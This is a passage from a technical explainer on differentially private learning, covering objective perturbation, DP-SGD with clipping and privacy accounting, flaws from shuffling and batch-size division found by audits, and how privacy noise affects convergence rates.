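The extra term tilts the loss surface and moves its minimum. The noise must mask one record's effect on the sum of the gradients. That effect is at most 2L, so the scale of the noise hardly depends on μ.

The privacy proof works backwards from the released model. The gradient of the tilted objective is zero at its minimum, so

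b = −n∇F(θ).

For a given dataset, exactly one noise vector could have produced θ. The change-of-variables rule for probability densities then gives

density of θ = (density of b) · |det(n∇²F(θ))|,

where ∇²F is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. Dividing this expression for one dataset by the same expression for its neighbour leaves a product of two ratios, and the proof bounds each of them.

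The density ratio compares the two noise vectors that would produce the same θ from the two datasets. These vectors differ by at most 2L. If the density of b is proportional to e^(−ε′‖b‖/(2L)), the triangle inequality bounds the ratio by e^(ε′), as in the proof for the Laplace mechanism.

The Jacobian ratio compares the determinants. Chaudhuri and colleagues consider generalised linear models, in which the loss depends on θ only through the weighted sum x·θ. An example with measurements x then curves the loss only in the direction of x, by at most some constant c, which is 1/4 for logistic regression. In n∇²F, regularisation contributes a curvature of nμ in every direction. Replacing one record therefore changes the determinant by a factor of at most

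(1 + c/(nμ))².

In the example above, nμ = 100, so the logarithm of this factor is 0.005. The Jacobian ratio therefore uses 1% of the privacy budget of 0.5, leaving ε′ = 0.495 for the density ratio. Weaker regularisation makes the logarithm much larger. With μ = 10⁻⁵ it would be 2.5, five times the whole budget, so the algorithm raises the regularisation to about 0.00019, at which the Jacobian ratio uses half of ε.

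Daniel Kifer, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta adapted the method to Gaussian noise in 2012. Redberg, Koskela and Wang (2024), in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation*, found a gap in the proof. With Gaussian noise, the density ratio depends on the inner product of b with the changed example's gradient at θ. The proof treated that gradient as independent of b, although θ is a function of b. Redberg and colleagues could repair the argument for generalised linear models, where the gradient always points along x and the only random quantity that matters is b·x, a single normal variable. For other convex models, their corrected bound grows with the number of parameters. The Jacobian part alone is d times larger, so with 1,000 parameters and nμ = 100 it could again be 2.5.

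### Why a tilt often costs less accuracy

Output perturbation adds the same amount of noise in every direction, enough for the flattest direction possible, where the curvature is only μ. Objective perturbation tilts the loss instead, which moves the minimum by roughly the size of the tilt divided by the curvature. The model therefore moves least in directions of high curvature, where errors raise the loss most. In the logistic regression example, a Gaussian tilt with the same calibration would move the model by about 0.19 in a direction with curvature 0.01, as output perturbation does, but by only 0.065 in a direction with curvature 0.03.

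Chaudhuri and colleagues prove upper bounds on how much each method raises the regularised training loss. The bound for output perturbation is larger by a factor of about (c + μ)/(2μ), which is 13 in this example. The actual difference may be smaller, since the bounds are not necessarily tight.

They also compared the methods on two datasets. Adult contains census records of 45,220 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They used 70,000 network connections from KDDCup99, some of them attacks. Always answering "no" gives an error of about 25% on Adult and 20% on KDDCup99. The table shows the lowest test errors at ε = 0.1 for logistic regression and for a smoothed support vector machine (SVM), another linear classifier.

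| Data and model | No privacy | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic | 15.3% | 24.0% | 21.6% |
| Adult, SVM | 15.2% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| KDDCup99, logistic | 0.16% | 3.04% | 1.13% |
| KDDCup99, SVM | 0.13% | 0.92% | 0.64% |

Objective perturbation did better than output perturbation in all four cases, but on Adult both private methods lost most of the ordinary classifier's improvement over always answering "no". They also needed far more regularisation. For logistic regression on Adult, the best μ was 10⁻⁷ without privacy, about 0.003 with objective perturbation and 0.01 with output perturbation. At μ = 0.001, output perturbation had an error of 43%, worse than always answering "no".

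These figures make the private methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose μ by comparing error rates and did not count the privacy loss from that choice in ε. They also offer a private alternative, which trains a model with each candidate μ on a separate part of the data and then picks one at random, favouring those with fewer mistakes. The Adult dataset was too small for this method.

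Objective perturbation also requires stronger assumptions about the loss. Its proof uses second derivatives, but the usual SVM loss has a corner where even the first derivative doesn't exist, so the experiments used a smoothed version.

### When the optimiser stops early

The equation b = −n∇F(θ) holds only at the exact minimum of the tilted objective. Optimisers stop when they are close enough to that minimum, so the model released in practice is not the one the proof describes. Being close does not guarantee privacy, because a program could return a point within 10⁻¹⁰ of the minimum and still encode someone's record in the last digits.

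For output perturbation this is easy to fix, because the noise is added after the optimiser has finished. If the optimiser's loss is within α of the minimum, strong convexity implies that its parameters are within √(2α/μ) of the minimiser. The analyst adds twice this distance to the sensitivity. *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (2021) includes such an allowance in its error bounds. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, the sensitivity in the example rises from 0.02 to 0.0203.

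Objective perturbation needs a second dose of noise. Iyengar, Near and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization*, proposed Approximate Minima Perturbation, which has three steps:

1. Draw a random tilt and add it to the objective.
2. Run any optimiser until the gradient of the tilted objective is at most γ long.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the result and release it.

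The optimiser stops within γ/μ of the exact minimiser, so its error can differ between neighbouring datasets by at most 2γ/μ. The final noise only has to hide that difference, which is at most 0.000002 when γ = 10⁻⁸ and μ = 0.01. If the analyst reserves 1% of ε and δ for this step, the final noise vector has a length of about 0.01, compared with 0.87 for output perturbation.

Iyengar and colleagues claimed the method was private for all smooth convex losses, but Redberg and colleagues found that the proof contained the same mistake about the noise. Their corrected proof treats the result as the sum of two private releases. One is the exact minimiser, and the other is the optimiser's error plus Gaussian noise. Composition gives the total privacy loss, which for generalised linear models does not depend explicitly on the number of parameters.

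Once the analyst has drawn the tilt, they can also try as many optimisers and learning rates as they like without further privacy loss, because the guarantee covers any point that meets the gradient condition. With DP-SGD, each trial run uses the data again and adds to the privacy loss. On the Adult dataset at ε = 0.1, Redberg and colleagues found that DP-SGD classified 81.6% of people correctly when the privacy loss from tuning its learning rate was not counted, but 78.3% when ε had to cover the tuning. Their version of Approximate Minima Perturbation reached 81.4%.

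Other comparisons disagree about which approach is more accurate. Iyengar and colleagues tested 13 datasets, including four from Uber, and found Approximate Minima Perturbation generally the most accurate. They did not count the privacy loss from tuning for any method. *Gradient Perturbation is Underrated for Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) found that adding noise to the gradients worked much better.

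### A guarantee for ordinary gradient descent

In October 2026, Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, showed that the final dose of noise is sometimes unnecessary. Their algorithm draws one Gaussian vector z with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, starts at θ₀ = 0, and takes N steps of ordinary gradient descent on the tilted objective:

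θ_(k+1) = θ_k − η(∇F(θ_k) + z).

It then releases θ_N without adding anything else.

A quadratic loss with one parameter shows why this can work. If ∇F(θ) = hθ + g, then after N steps

θ_N = −(g + z) · (1 − (1 − ηh)^N)/h.

For any dataset, different values of z give different values of θ_N, even if the algorithm stops far from the minimum. Someone who knew the data could therefore recover z from θ_N, which is all that the change-of-variables argument requires.

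For other losses the curvature changes along the path, and with several parameters its effects at successive steps combine in complicated ways. Watkins and Arora compare the real run with a simplified one that fixes the Hessian at its value at θ_N. The simplified run has a formula like the one above, and its difference from the real run shrinks geometrically as N grows. After enough steps, the map from z to θ_N is invertible over the range where z almost always falls, and the proof can again bound a density ratio and a Jacobian ratio.

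The theorem requires a generalised linear model with a squared penalty on its parameters and records of bounded length. The loss must be convex with bounded first and second derivatives, and its second derivative must not change too abruptly. Logistic regression satisfies these conditions. The learning rate must be at most 1 divided by the largest curvature of F.

Let G = 2L/n be the most that replacing one record can change the gradient of F. The guarantee then has the form

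δ ≤ e^(−u²/2) + √(2/π) · (G/σ) · e^(−σ²(ε − ε₀)²/(2G²)), for every ε ≥ ε₀,

ε₀ = G²/(2σ²) + ln(1 + c/(nμ)) + r_N.

The term e^(−u²/2) accounts for the small chance that z is too large for the argument. The analyst can reduce it by choosing a larger u, which requires slightly more steps. The first two parts of ε₀ come from the density ratio and the Jacobian ratio. The last part, r_N, comes from stopping early. It shrinks geometrically as N grows, and the guarantee approaches the one for the exact minimiser.

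Watkins and Arora work through an example of logistic regression with a million records, 10,000 parameters, μ = 0.01 and σ = 5G. The theorem applies from 1,319 steps onward, and a sharper form of the bound gives δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ at ε = 1. A more detailed calculation shows that 519 steps are enough for δ below 10⁻⁷. The noise raises the average training loss by at most 0.00005, which is small compared with the loss of 0.69 for a model that ignores its inputs.

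The starting point must not depend on z. In the quadratic example, starting at a multiple of z adds another term in z to θ_N. For some learning rates the two terms cancel, and the algorithm releases a model with no noise.

Avoiding the final noise can require more computation. In a typical setting where μ shrinks as 1/√n, the theorem requires on the order of n^1.5 · log n single-example gradient evaluations. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (2019) adds noise at the end and, with a faster optimiser, requires only about n log n evaluations.

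### Why neural networks need another method

Both methods rely on convexity, and a neural network's loss is not convex. Suppose a loss has two almost equally low minima, at θ = −1 and θ = 1. Replacing one record can change which of them is lower, and the exact minimiser then jumps by 2, however large the dataset is. Output perturbation would need enough noise to hide that jump. The proof for objective perturbation also fails, because several values of θ can satisfy b = −n∇F(θ) for the same b, and the determinant can be zero at some of them. In addition, no practical optimiser can be relied on to find the global minimum of a neural network's loss.

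Some variants cover non-convex losses. Watkins and Arora cite a 2020 method by Seth Neel and colleagues that needs only the loss and its slope to be bounded. However, its error bound includes a factor of d^(5/4), where d is the number of parameters. This factor is about 30 million for a model with a million parameters.

The gradient at any given point is much easier to protect than the minimiser because it is an average over the examples, whatever the shape of the loss. DP-SGD therefore adds noise to the gradients.

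## How DP-SGD trains a model privately

At every training step, DP-SGD clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum.

### The algorithm

Before training, the developer chooses a sampling rate q, a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a learning rate η and a number of steps T. For n training examples, each step then runs as follows:

1. Form a batch by including each example independently with probability q. This is Poisson sampling.
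2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of the loss on each example in the batch.
3. Replace gᵢ with gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). This shortens any gradient longer than C to length C and leaves the others unchanged.
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
6. Divide by the expected batch size qn, multiply by η, and subtract the result from the parameters.

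Developers of non-private models also clip gradients to keep training stable, but they usually clip only the batch average. A single very large gradient can still determine the direction of that average, so DP-SGD has to compute and clip each example's gradient separately to limit its influence. This makes training slower and uses more memory.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) credits the method to three papers. In 2013, Shuang Song, Kamalika Chaudhuri and Anand Sarwate added noise to the updates of stochastic gradient descent. In 2014, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta proved how accurate such methods can be on convex problems. Both papers assumed that gradients have bounded length. Gradients in a neural network have no such bound, so Abadi, McMahan and colleagues clipped each one in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). They also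 introduced a method that bounds the total privacy loss much more tightly.

Laplace noise is normally too large for models with many parameters, but *LAP2* (Mohammady, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter bound on its privacy loss when gradients are clipped by their Euclidean length. A language model with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned this way at ε = 0.54, classified the sentiment of 87.9% of sentences correctly, compared with 87.2% for Gaussian noise and 49.0% for the standard Laplace method.

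### One step with three examples

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the model has one parameter. A batch contains three examples whose gradients have lengths 0.5, 3 and 10. The gradient of length 10 points in the opposite direction from the other two.

| Example | Gradient | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 3 | 1 |
| Third | −10 | −1 |
| Sum | −6.5 | 0.5 |

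Removing the third example changes the clipped sum from 0.5 to 1.5, whereas it would change the unclipped sum from −6.5 to 3.5. No example can change the clipped sum by more than C, which is 1 here, so noise in proportion to C can hide any of them. At σ = 1, the noise in the average of the three has a standard deviation of 0.33, larger than the average itself (0.17). In a batch of 600, the standard deviation would be 0.0017.

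Clipping has also reversed the direction of the step. The true average gradient is −2.17, so ordinary gradient descent would increase the parameter, whereas DP-SGD decreases it (apart from the noise). Taking many steps averages out the noise but not this bias.

Clipping can make DP-SGD settle near the median instead of the mean. Suppose the data are 0, 1 and 10, and the loss on each value x is ½(θ − x)². Ordinary gradient descent finds the mean, 3.67. With a clipping threshold of C = 1, the clipped gradients at θ = 1 are 1, 0 and −1. These sum to zero, so DP-SGD settles around 1, the median. Taking more steps or adding less noise would not bring it closer to 3.67.

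A higher clipping norm C reduces the bias but increases the noise, as with the salary cap in a private average. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training. Measuring that median on the private data also uses some of the privacy budget.

### The privacy loss of one step

Adding or removing an example changes the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, and the noise has standard deviation σC, so C cancels and the privacy loss depends only on σ. If the example were certain to be in the batch, the step would be a Gaussian mechanism with ρ = 1/(2σ²). Replacing an example can change the sum by as much as 2C, which makes ρ four times larger. The figures below are for addition or removal.

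Random sampling reduces the loss because the example usually isn't in the batch. Let P₀ be the distribution of the step's output without the example, and P₁ the distribution when the example is in the batch. If the dataset includes the example, the output has the distribution (1 − q)P₀ + qP₁. Suppose the step is (ε, δ)-private when the example is in the batch. Then for any set S of outputs,

(1 − q)P₀(S) + qP₁(S) ≤ (1 + q(e^ε − 1)) · P₀(S) + qδ.

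With sampling, the step is therefore (ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)), qδ)-private. A similar calculation covers the opposite direction. For small ε, the first parameter is about qε. This effect is called privacy amplification by sampling, and it requires the developer to keep the batches secret. An observer who knew that the example was in a particular batch would compare P₁ with P₀, as without sampling.

At σ = 4, for instance, the Gaussian mechanism has ε = 1.18 at δ = 10⁻⁷. A sampling rate of 1% reduces this to ε = 0.022 at δ = 10⁻⁹.

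### Adding up the steps

A privacy accountant is a program that calculates the total privacy loss of a training run. The result can vary greatly with the method it uses. One example is a run with 60,000 training records, q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps (100 epochs), with a target δ of 10⁻⁵.

| Accounting method | ε |
|---|---|
| Simple composition | 224 |
| Strong composition | 9.34 |
| Rényi, as calculated in 2016 | 1.26 |
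| Rényi, with a newer conversion to ε | 1.04 |
| Numerical | 0.95 |

Simple composition multiplies the loss of one step, 0.0224 before rounding, by 10,000. The total is about 224, which guarantees almost nothing. Strong composition, a general theorem for (ε, δ) guarantees, accounts for the partial cancellation of positive and negative losses but doesn't use the shape of the noise distribution. Abadi and colleagues calculated that it gives 9.34, compared with 1.26 for their own method, the moments accountant.

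The moments accountant is a form of Rényi accounting. Measured in units of C along the direction of the example's gradient, the noisy sum without the example has the distribution N(0, σ²). With the example, it is a mixture of N(0, σ²) with weight 1 − q and N(1, σ²) with weight q. Huang (2026), in *Revisiting Privacy Amplification by Subsampling in Selective Release DPSGD*, gives the standard formula for the Rényi divergence between them at a whole-number order α:

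R(α) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln Σₖ (α choose k) (1 − q)^(α−k) q^k e^(k(k−1)/(2σ²)),

with k running from 0 to α. The accountant multiplies R(α) by the number of steps, converts the total to ε, and repeats this for many orders to find the smallest result. The newer conversion adds

(ln(1/δ) + (α − 1) ln(1 − 1/α) − ln α)/(α − 1).

In this run the best whole-number order is 17. At that order, R is 0.0000554 per step, which adds up to 0.554 over 10,000 steps. The conversion adds 0.482, for an ε of 1.04. The older conversion adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) instead. Its best order is 20, where the steps total 0.653 and the conversion adds 0.606, for an ε of 1.26.

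When q is small and σ is not, R(α) is close to αq²(e^(1/σ²) − 1)/2, so the privacy loss per step is roughly proportional to the square of the sampling rate. Halving q and keeping the same number of epochs doubles the number of steps but quarters the loss of each, so the total Rényi loss halves. But each step then averages the noise over half as many examples, which is why developers of private language models often use very large batches.

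A numerical accountant avoids the conversion. It tabulates the probability distribution of one step's privacy loss on a fine grid, combines 10,000 copies to get the distribution of the total loss, and finds the smallest ε for the chosen δ. The grid introduces a small error, which the program can bound above and below.

The difference between Rényi and numerical accounting is larger when there is little noise. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) considered 10,000 steps with σ = 0.5, q = 0.0001 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Rényi accounting gave an ε of 3.43 and numerical accounting gave 1.96. In the Rényi formula, the total divergence is only 0.02 at order 4 but 5.9 at order 5, because the last term of the sum grows extremely fast with the order. The accountant therefore has to use a low order, where converting to ε adds a lot.

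A better accountant gives a tighter bound on what the same training run could reveal, but it does not make the trained model more private. The developer of the next model can use the tighter bound to add less noise for the same stated ε. The developer has to either fix the privacy parameters and the number of steps in advance, as Abadi and colleagues did, or use an accountant designed for choices made during training.

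### What the proof assumes about the adversary

The proof treats all T noisy gradients as published. Anyone with these gradients and the starting point can reconstruct every intermediate model, so the guarantee also covers an adversary who sees all of these models. Releasing only the final model is post-processing and has the same guarantee. Analyses that assume the intermediate models stay secret can sometimes prove a stronger one.

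The adversary may also know, or even have chosen, every other training example. Abadi and colleagues considered this realistic for crowdsourced data. The adversary doesn't know the noise or which examples were in each batch.

The proof also assumes the worst case for the gradients, in which the target example's gradient has the full length C at every step and points in a direction the adversary knows. In an actual run, many gradients are shorter than C, particularly once the model fits an example well. The stated ε is therefore an upper bound, and most examples in a typical run probably lose less privacy. But many programs don't carry out the steps that the proof describes, and the bound doesn't apply to them.

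### Shuffled batches

Poisson sampling is awkward in practice because it requires random access to the whole dataset and the batch size changes at every step. With 60,000 examples and q = 0.01, the batch size averages 600 with a standard deviation of 24. Fast hardware and compilers work best with fixed-size batches, so most programs shuffle the dataset once per epoch and cut it into equal batches. Abadi and colleagues described shuffling for efficiency but assumed Poisson sampling in their analysis, and many later developers did the same.

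Chua and colleagues showed that this can greatly understate ε. In their run with σ = 0.5, ε is below 1.96 for Poisson sampling but above 10.99 for shuffling. Using the batches in a fixed order gives 11.00. At σ = 1.3, ε is below 0.031 for Poisson sampling and above 0.26 for shuffling.

Shuffling reveals more because batches of fixed size make the examples' positions depend on one another. Suppose the target example has a clipped gradient of +1 and all the other examples have −1. The neighbouring dataset, of the same size, replaces the target with a blank record whose gradient is always 0. With b examples per batch, the clipped gradients sum to −b in a batch of ordinary examples, −b + 2 in the batch with the target, and −b + 1 in the batch with the blank record.

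An adversary could look for any noisy sum above −b + 3. In the run with σ = 0.5, the probability of finding one is 2.3% if the target is in the data and 0.0042% if the blank replaces it. A guarantee with ε = 1.96 and δ = 10⁻⁶ would limit the first probability to at most 0.03%. Under Poisson sampling, each example enters a batch independently, so the adversary learns nothing from the other examples about which batches contain the target.

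These are worst-case datasets, but audits have also found excess leakage in shuffled training of neural networks. In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) trained a small image classifier on pictures of clothing with a stated ε of 1. Their audit showed that the true ε was at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but found a lower bound of only 0.96 with batches of 1,000, which is consistent with the stated value. They note that the excess often appears only with small batches and fairly strong adversaries, such as those who can insert their own gradients.

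Incomplete shuffling can be worse. Some programs shuffle only within a limited buffer, and others form the batches first and then shuffle their order. When the stated ε was 0.1, Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of at least 0.29 for the first method and at least 1.00 for the second. They found such variations in 2.6% of the public repositories of non-private training code they examined.

A developer can correct the stated ε without retraining by calculating it without the privacy benefit of random sampling. Shuffling is at least as private as a fixed order, so a guarantee for a fixed order also holds for a shuffled run. In a fixed order, each example contributes to exactly one noisy sum per epoch, so the 100-epoch run with σ = 4 is equivalent to one Gaussian release with a noise multiplier of 4/√100 = 0.4. This gives an ε of 13.2, a far weaker guarantee than the 0.95 calculated for Poisson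 sampling.

For a new run, the developer can use Poisson sampling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) implemented it for large datasets by preparing the batches in parallel on many machines. The developer can also use balls-and-bins sampling, which assigns each example independently to one random batch per epoch. It runs much like shuffling, but because the batch sizes vary, knowing the other examples' positions no longer reveals the target's.

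Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD*, report that in practical settings balls-and-bins sampling is about as private as Poisson sampling or better, and that it produces models about as accurate as shuffling does at the same noise multiplier. *Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) found balls-and-bins and Poisson sampling similar at small ε but Poisson sampling substantially better at large ε. Privacy accounting for balls-and-bins sampling first relied on numerical methods, but *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (2026) has since derived explicit formulas that bound its privacy. Poisson sampling was still the most common choice in analyses of DP-SGD in early 2026, according to *DP-λCGD* (2026).

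### Dividing by the batch size

The last line of the algorithm can also break the privacy guarantee. The standard proof covers the noisy sum, and dividing that sum by a fixed number is harmless post-processing. But the algorithm divides by the expected batch size qn, which depends on the size of the dataset and so changes when someone adds or removes a record. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) analysed this discrepancy.

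For neighbouring datasets of four and five records, the noise after the division is 25% larger for the smaller dataset. If the model has 100 parameters, an observer who can subtract the gradients sees 100 independent noise values. The observer can estimate the standard deviation from them to within about 7%, which is enough to tell the datasets apart without knowing anything about the extra record's gradient. More parameters make the estimate more precise, so the guarantee weakens as the model grows, whereas the privacy of the noisy sum doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

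For large datasets the difference is much smaller. With 60,000 records, adding one changes the noise level by one part in 60,000, while a single step of training a model with 1.5 million parameters allows the noise level to be estimated only to about one part in 1,700. Wang and colleagues still calculate that the guarantee for a single step is noticeably weaker than stated, partly because the stated privacy loss per step is tiny.

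Rounding can make the problem worse. By default, versions 1.0 to 1.5.4 of Opacus, Meta's open-source library for DP-SGD, divide by qn rounded down to a whole number. At q = 0.005, most neighbouring datasets have the same divisor, and the standard guarantee holds for them. But the divisor is 700 for 140,199 records and 701 for 140,200. The scale of the noise then differs by one part in 700, and an observer who knew the batch could detect that difference from one step of training a model with 1.5 million parameters. This happens at only one dataset size in 200, but differential privacy has to hold for all of them.

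Some other programs divide by the actual size of each batch. According to Wang and colleagues, this also weakens the guarantee, especially at high sampling rates.

The practical importance of these results is less clear than for shuffling. Wang and colleagues audited four published training methods and found that all four leaked more than the standard guarantee allows, but each audit covered a single step on datasets of about five records. For larger datasets, they calculated how weak the provable guarantee becomes rather than demonstrating an attack. The problem also depends on the definition of neighbours. If the neighbouring dataset has a blank record in place of the missing one, n stays the same and dividing by qn is harmless.

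To fix this, the developer can divide the sum by a constant that doesn't depend on the exact size of the dataset, or leave the sum undivided and choose a smaller learning rate. In Opacus 1.5.4, setting the loss reduction to "sum" leaves the sum undivided, which matches the standard proof.

### Other errors in the code

*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected their guarantees. Wang and colleagues describe one case in which Opacus reported an ε of about 1.2 on a small dataset, but an audit measured about 2.5. The reported and measured values agreed on large datasets.

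Ordinary audits need many training runs and can't locate the error. Cebere and colleagues instead run a program on one dataset and record the output of every step that adds noise. They then run it on a neighbouring dataset and substitute the recorded outputs. Any step that should depend only on those outputs must now behave identically, so a difference shows that private data has leaked into it. The test also measures the distance between the two runs' inputs to each noisy step. If that distance exceeds the declared sensitivity, the program adds too little noise. The check takes little enough computation that developers can repeat it whenever they change the code.

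Changes to the algorithm can also invalidate its privacy accounting. Differentially Private Selective Update and Release (DPSUR), a variant of DP-SGD, keeps an update only if a noisy test suggests that it improved the model. Its accounting assumes that each example has probability q of being in an accepted batch. Huang points out that the probability is higher for an example that helps a batch pass the test. Suppose the test's noise has a standard deviation of 1, one example can shift the result by 0.5, and without noise the result is never more than 1 short of passing. In Huang's bound, the sampling rate for accepted batches can then be up to 1.94 times q. Since the privacy loss per step grows roughly with the square of the sampling rate, the actual loss could be nearly four times the stated amount. Huang corrects this by using the higher rate in the accounting and limiting how far each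 example can shift the test result.

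## How privacy noise slows optimisation, and how correlated noise reduces the cost

The noise that DP-SGD adds to each gradient has mean zero, so the errors of different steps partly cancel. Training still approaches a minimum, but more slowly, and it stops improving at a higher loss. For convex losses, a short proof shows how much higher.

### Why gradient descent tolerates noise

Suppose the empirical risk F is convex, each example's gradient is at most L long, and the parameters must stay in a convex set of diameter D. Clipping is then unnecessary. Noisy gradient descent repeats the step

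θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η(∇F(θ_t) + z_t)

and moves the result to the nearest point of the set if it falls outside. Each of the d coordinates of z_t is normal with standard deviation σ. Here σ is the noise in the average gradient itself, not the noise multiplier.

Wu (2021), in *Lecture 13*, follows the squared distance to a minimiser θ*. Writing g_t for the noisy gradient, we get

‖θ_(t+1) − θ*‖² ≤ ‖θ_t − θ*‖² − 2η⟨g_t, θ_t − θ*⟩ + η²‖g_t‖².

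The noise has zero mean, so it does not change the average of the middle term. By convexity, the inner product in that term is on average at least F(θ_t) − F(θ*), so a step from a point with high loss tends to reduce the distance. The noise changes the average of only the last term, where the expected squared length of g_t is at most L² + dσ².

The squared distance starts at D² or less and cannot fall below zero. Adding up T steps therefore gives

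average excess loss ≤ D²/(2ηT) + η(L² + dσ²)/2.

By convexity, the average of all the parameter values visited has an excess loss no larger than this. The best learning rate, η = D/√(T(L² + dσ²)), makes the bound

D√(L² + dσ²)/√T.

For any fixed σ, this goes to zero as T grows. The argument fails for errors that do not average out, such as the bias from clipping.

### Why more steps do not remove the cost

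Under differential privacy σ cannot stay fixed, because each step uses the data again. Replacing one record moves the average gradient by at most 2L/n, and moves the whole sequence of T gradients by at most 2L√T/n in Euclidean distance. For ε below 1, the standard Gaussian formula then requires

σ = 2L√(2T ln(1.25/δ))/(nε).

The variance σ² is proportional to T. Substituting it into the bound gives

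DL · √(1/T + 8d ln(1.25/δ)/(n²ε²)).

The first term under the root shrinks as T grows, but the second does not depend on T, so the excess loss levels off at order DL√(d ln(1/δ))/(nε).

The table shows the bound for 100,000 records and 1,000 parameters at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, with D = L = 1, so the loss can vary by at most 1 over the whole set.

| Steps, T | Typical length of the noise vector | Bound on excess loss |
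|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.032 |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.012 |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 0.0074 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.7 | 0.0068 |

In the last row, the noise vector is almost seven times as long as the longest possible gradient, yet the bound is slightly better than in the row above. The bound cannot fall below 0.0067. The two terms are equal at about 22,000 steps, and further steps improve the bound only slightly.

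The learning rate has to shrink as the noise grows. Suppose a developer finds the best learning rate for 22,000 steps, then extends the run to a million steps, raises σ to keep the same ε, and keeps the learning rate unchanged. The bound rises from 0.0095 to 0.109.

Full-batch steps also require a lot of computation, since 22,000 of them on this dataset take 2.2 billion gradient evaluations. According to Wu, DP-SGD often achieves about the same privacy and accuracy with roughly 1/n of the computation, because random sampling reduces the privacy loss of each step.

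### The best possible rates

No private algorithm can do much better than this on convex losses in general. The table gives the optimal excess risk, leaving out constants, logarithms, and factors such as D and L.

| Loss | Risk | Optimal excess risk |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Empirical | √d/(nε) |
| Strongly convex | Empirical | d/(n²ε²) |
| Convex | Population | 1/√n + √d/(nε) |

As Watkins and Arora recount, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta established the two empirical rates in 2014, using a noisy SGD that takes n² steps. Bassily, Vitaly Feldman, Kunal Talwar and Thakurta added the population rate in 2019. In 2020, Feldman, Tomer Koren and Talwar achieved the population rate for sufficiently smooth losses with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to n.

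The lower bounds are closely related to those for private mean estimation. If the loss on a record x is the strongly convex function ½‖θ − x‖², the minimiser is the average record, and the excess loss is half the squared error of the estimate. A private optimiser that achieved a lower excess loss than d/(n²ε²) here would also estimate means more accurately than any private method can. The strongly convex rate is the square of the convex one because, near a minimum with positive curvature, the loss rises with the square of the distance.

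The population rate has a sampling term, 1/√n, and a privacy term, √d/(nε). Privacy does not change the leading-order error when the second term is much smaller than the first, that is, when d is much smaller than nε². With a million records and 10,000 parameters, the sampling term is 0.001. The privacy term is 0.0001 at ε = 1 and rises to 0.001 at ε = 0.1.

This condition is too optimistic because it omits some factors. In the bound for noisy gradient descent, d is multiplied by 8 ln(1.25/δ), which is about 112 at δ = 10⁻⁶. The two terms could therefore be equal at about a hundredth of the number of parameters that the condition gives.

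### When the number of parameters overstates the cost

For a neural network with 100 million parameters and a million training records, √d/(nε) is ten times the sampling term at ε = 1. This rate describes the worst convex loss. It would make private training of very large networks nearly pointless if it applied to every model, but many losses are insensitive to most of the noise.

The clearest case is a generalised linear model, where each gradient is a multiple of a record x. If all the records lie in an r-dimensional subspace, so do the gradients, and r is their rank. Noise outside the subspace changes the parameters but not the training loss.

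The convergence proof then only has to follow the distance to θ* within the subspace, where the noise has an expected squared length of rσ² instead of dσ². The privacy cost becomes

DL√(r ln(1/δ))/(nε), up to a constant,

where D is now the distance from the starting point to the nearest minimiser. The parameters must be unconstrained. If the algorithm had to pull them back into a ball, irrelevant noise could push them outside it, and the correction would then shrink the relevant coordinates too. Shuang Song, Thomas Steinke, Om Thakkar and Abhradeep Thakurta proved rates of this kind in 2021, together with the first lower bound for unconstrained problems.

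A text classifier with a million word weights might be trained on 20,000 documents. Those documents span at most 20,000 dimensions, so the bound on the loss added by privacy noise is at least seven times smaller than it would be if it depended on the number of weights. In general r cannot exceed n, so for these models the added loss is at most on the order of DL√(ln(1/δ))/(ε√n). Once a model has n parameters, adding more raises this bound only if it also increases D.

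A neural network's gradients do not usually lie in a fixed small subspace, but its loss may be nearly flat in most directions. After T steps, independent noise has moved the parameters by about ησ√T in each direction. Where the curvature is h, this raises the loss by about

hη²σ²T/2,

provided that the run is too short for the gradient to pull the parameters back. The cost then depends on the total curvature of these directions. A million directions with curvature 0.000001 cost no more than ten with curvature 0.1. This calculation treats the loss as quadratic, so for a real network it explains why size may do little harm but guarantees nothing.

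### Splitting the risk of noisy SGD into three parts

Upper bounds do not show how much of the error in a particular run comes from privacy. Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025), in *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, found an exact answer for linear regression in the limit of many parameters. Their algorithm passes through the data once, uses one record per step, and does not clip gradients. With n and d of similar size, the population risk follows a nearly deterministic curve that is the sum of

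- the risk that noiseless gradient descent with very small steps would have at that time,
- the effect of sampling one record at a time, and
- the effect of the noise added for privacy.

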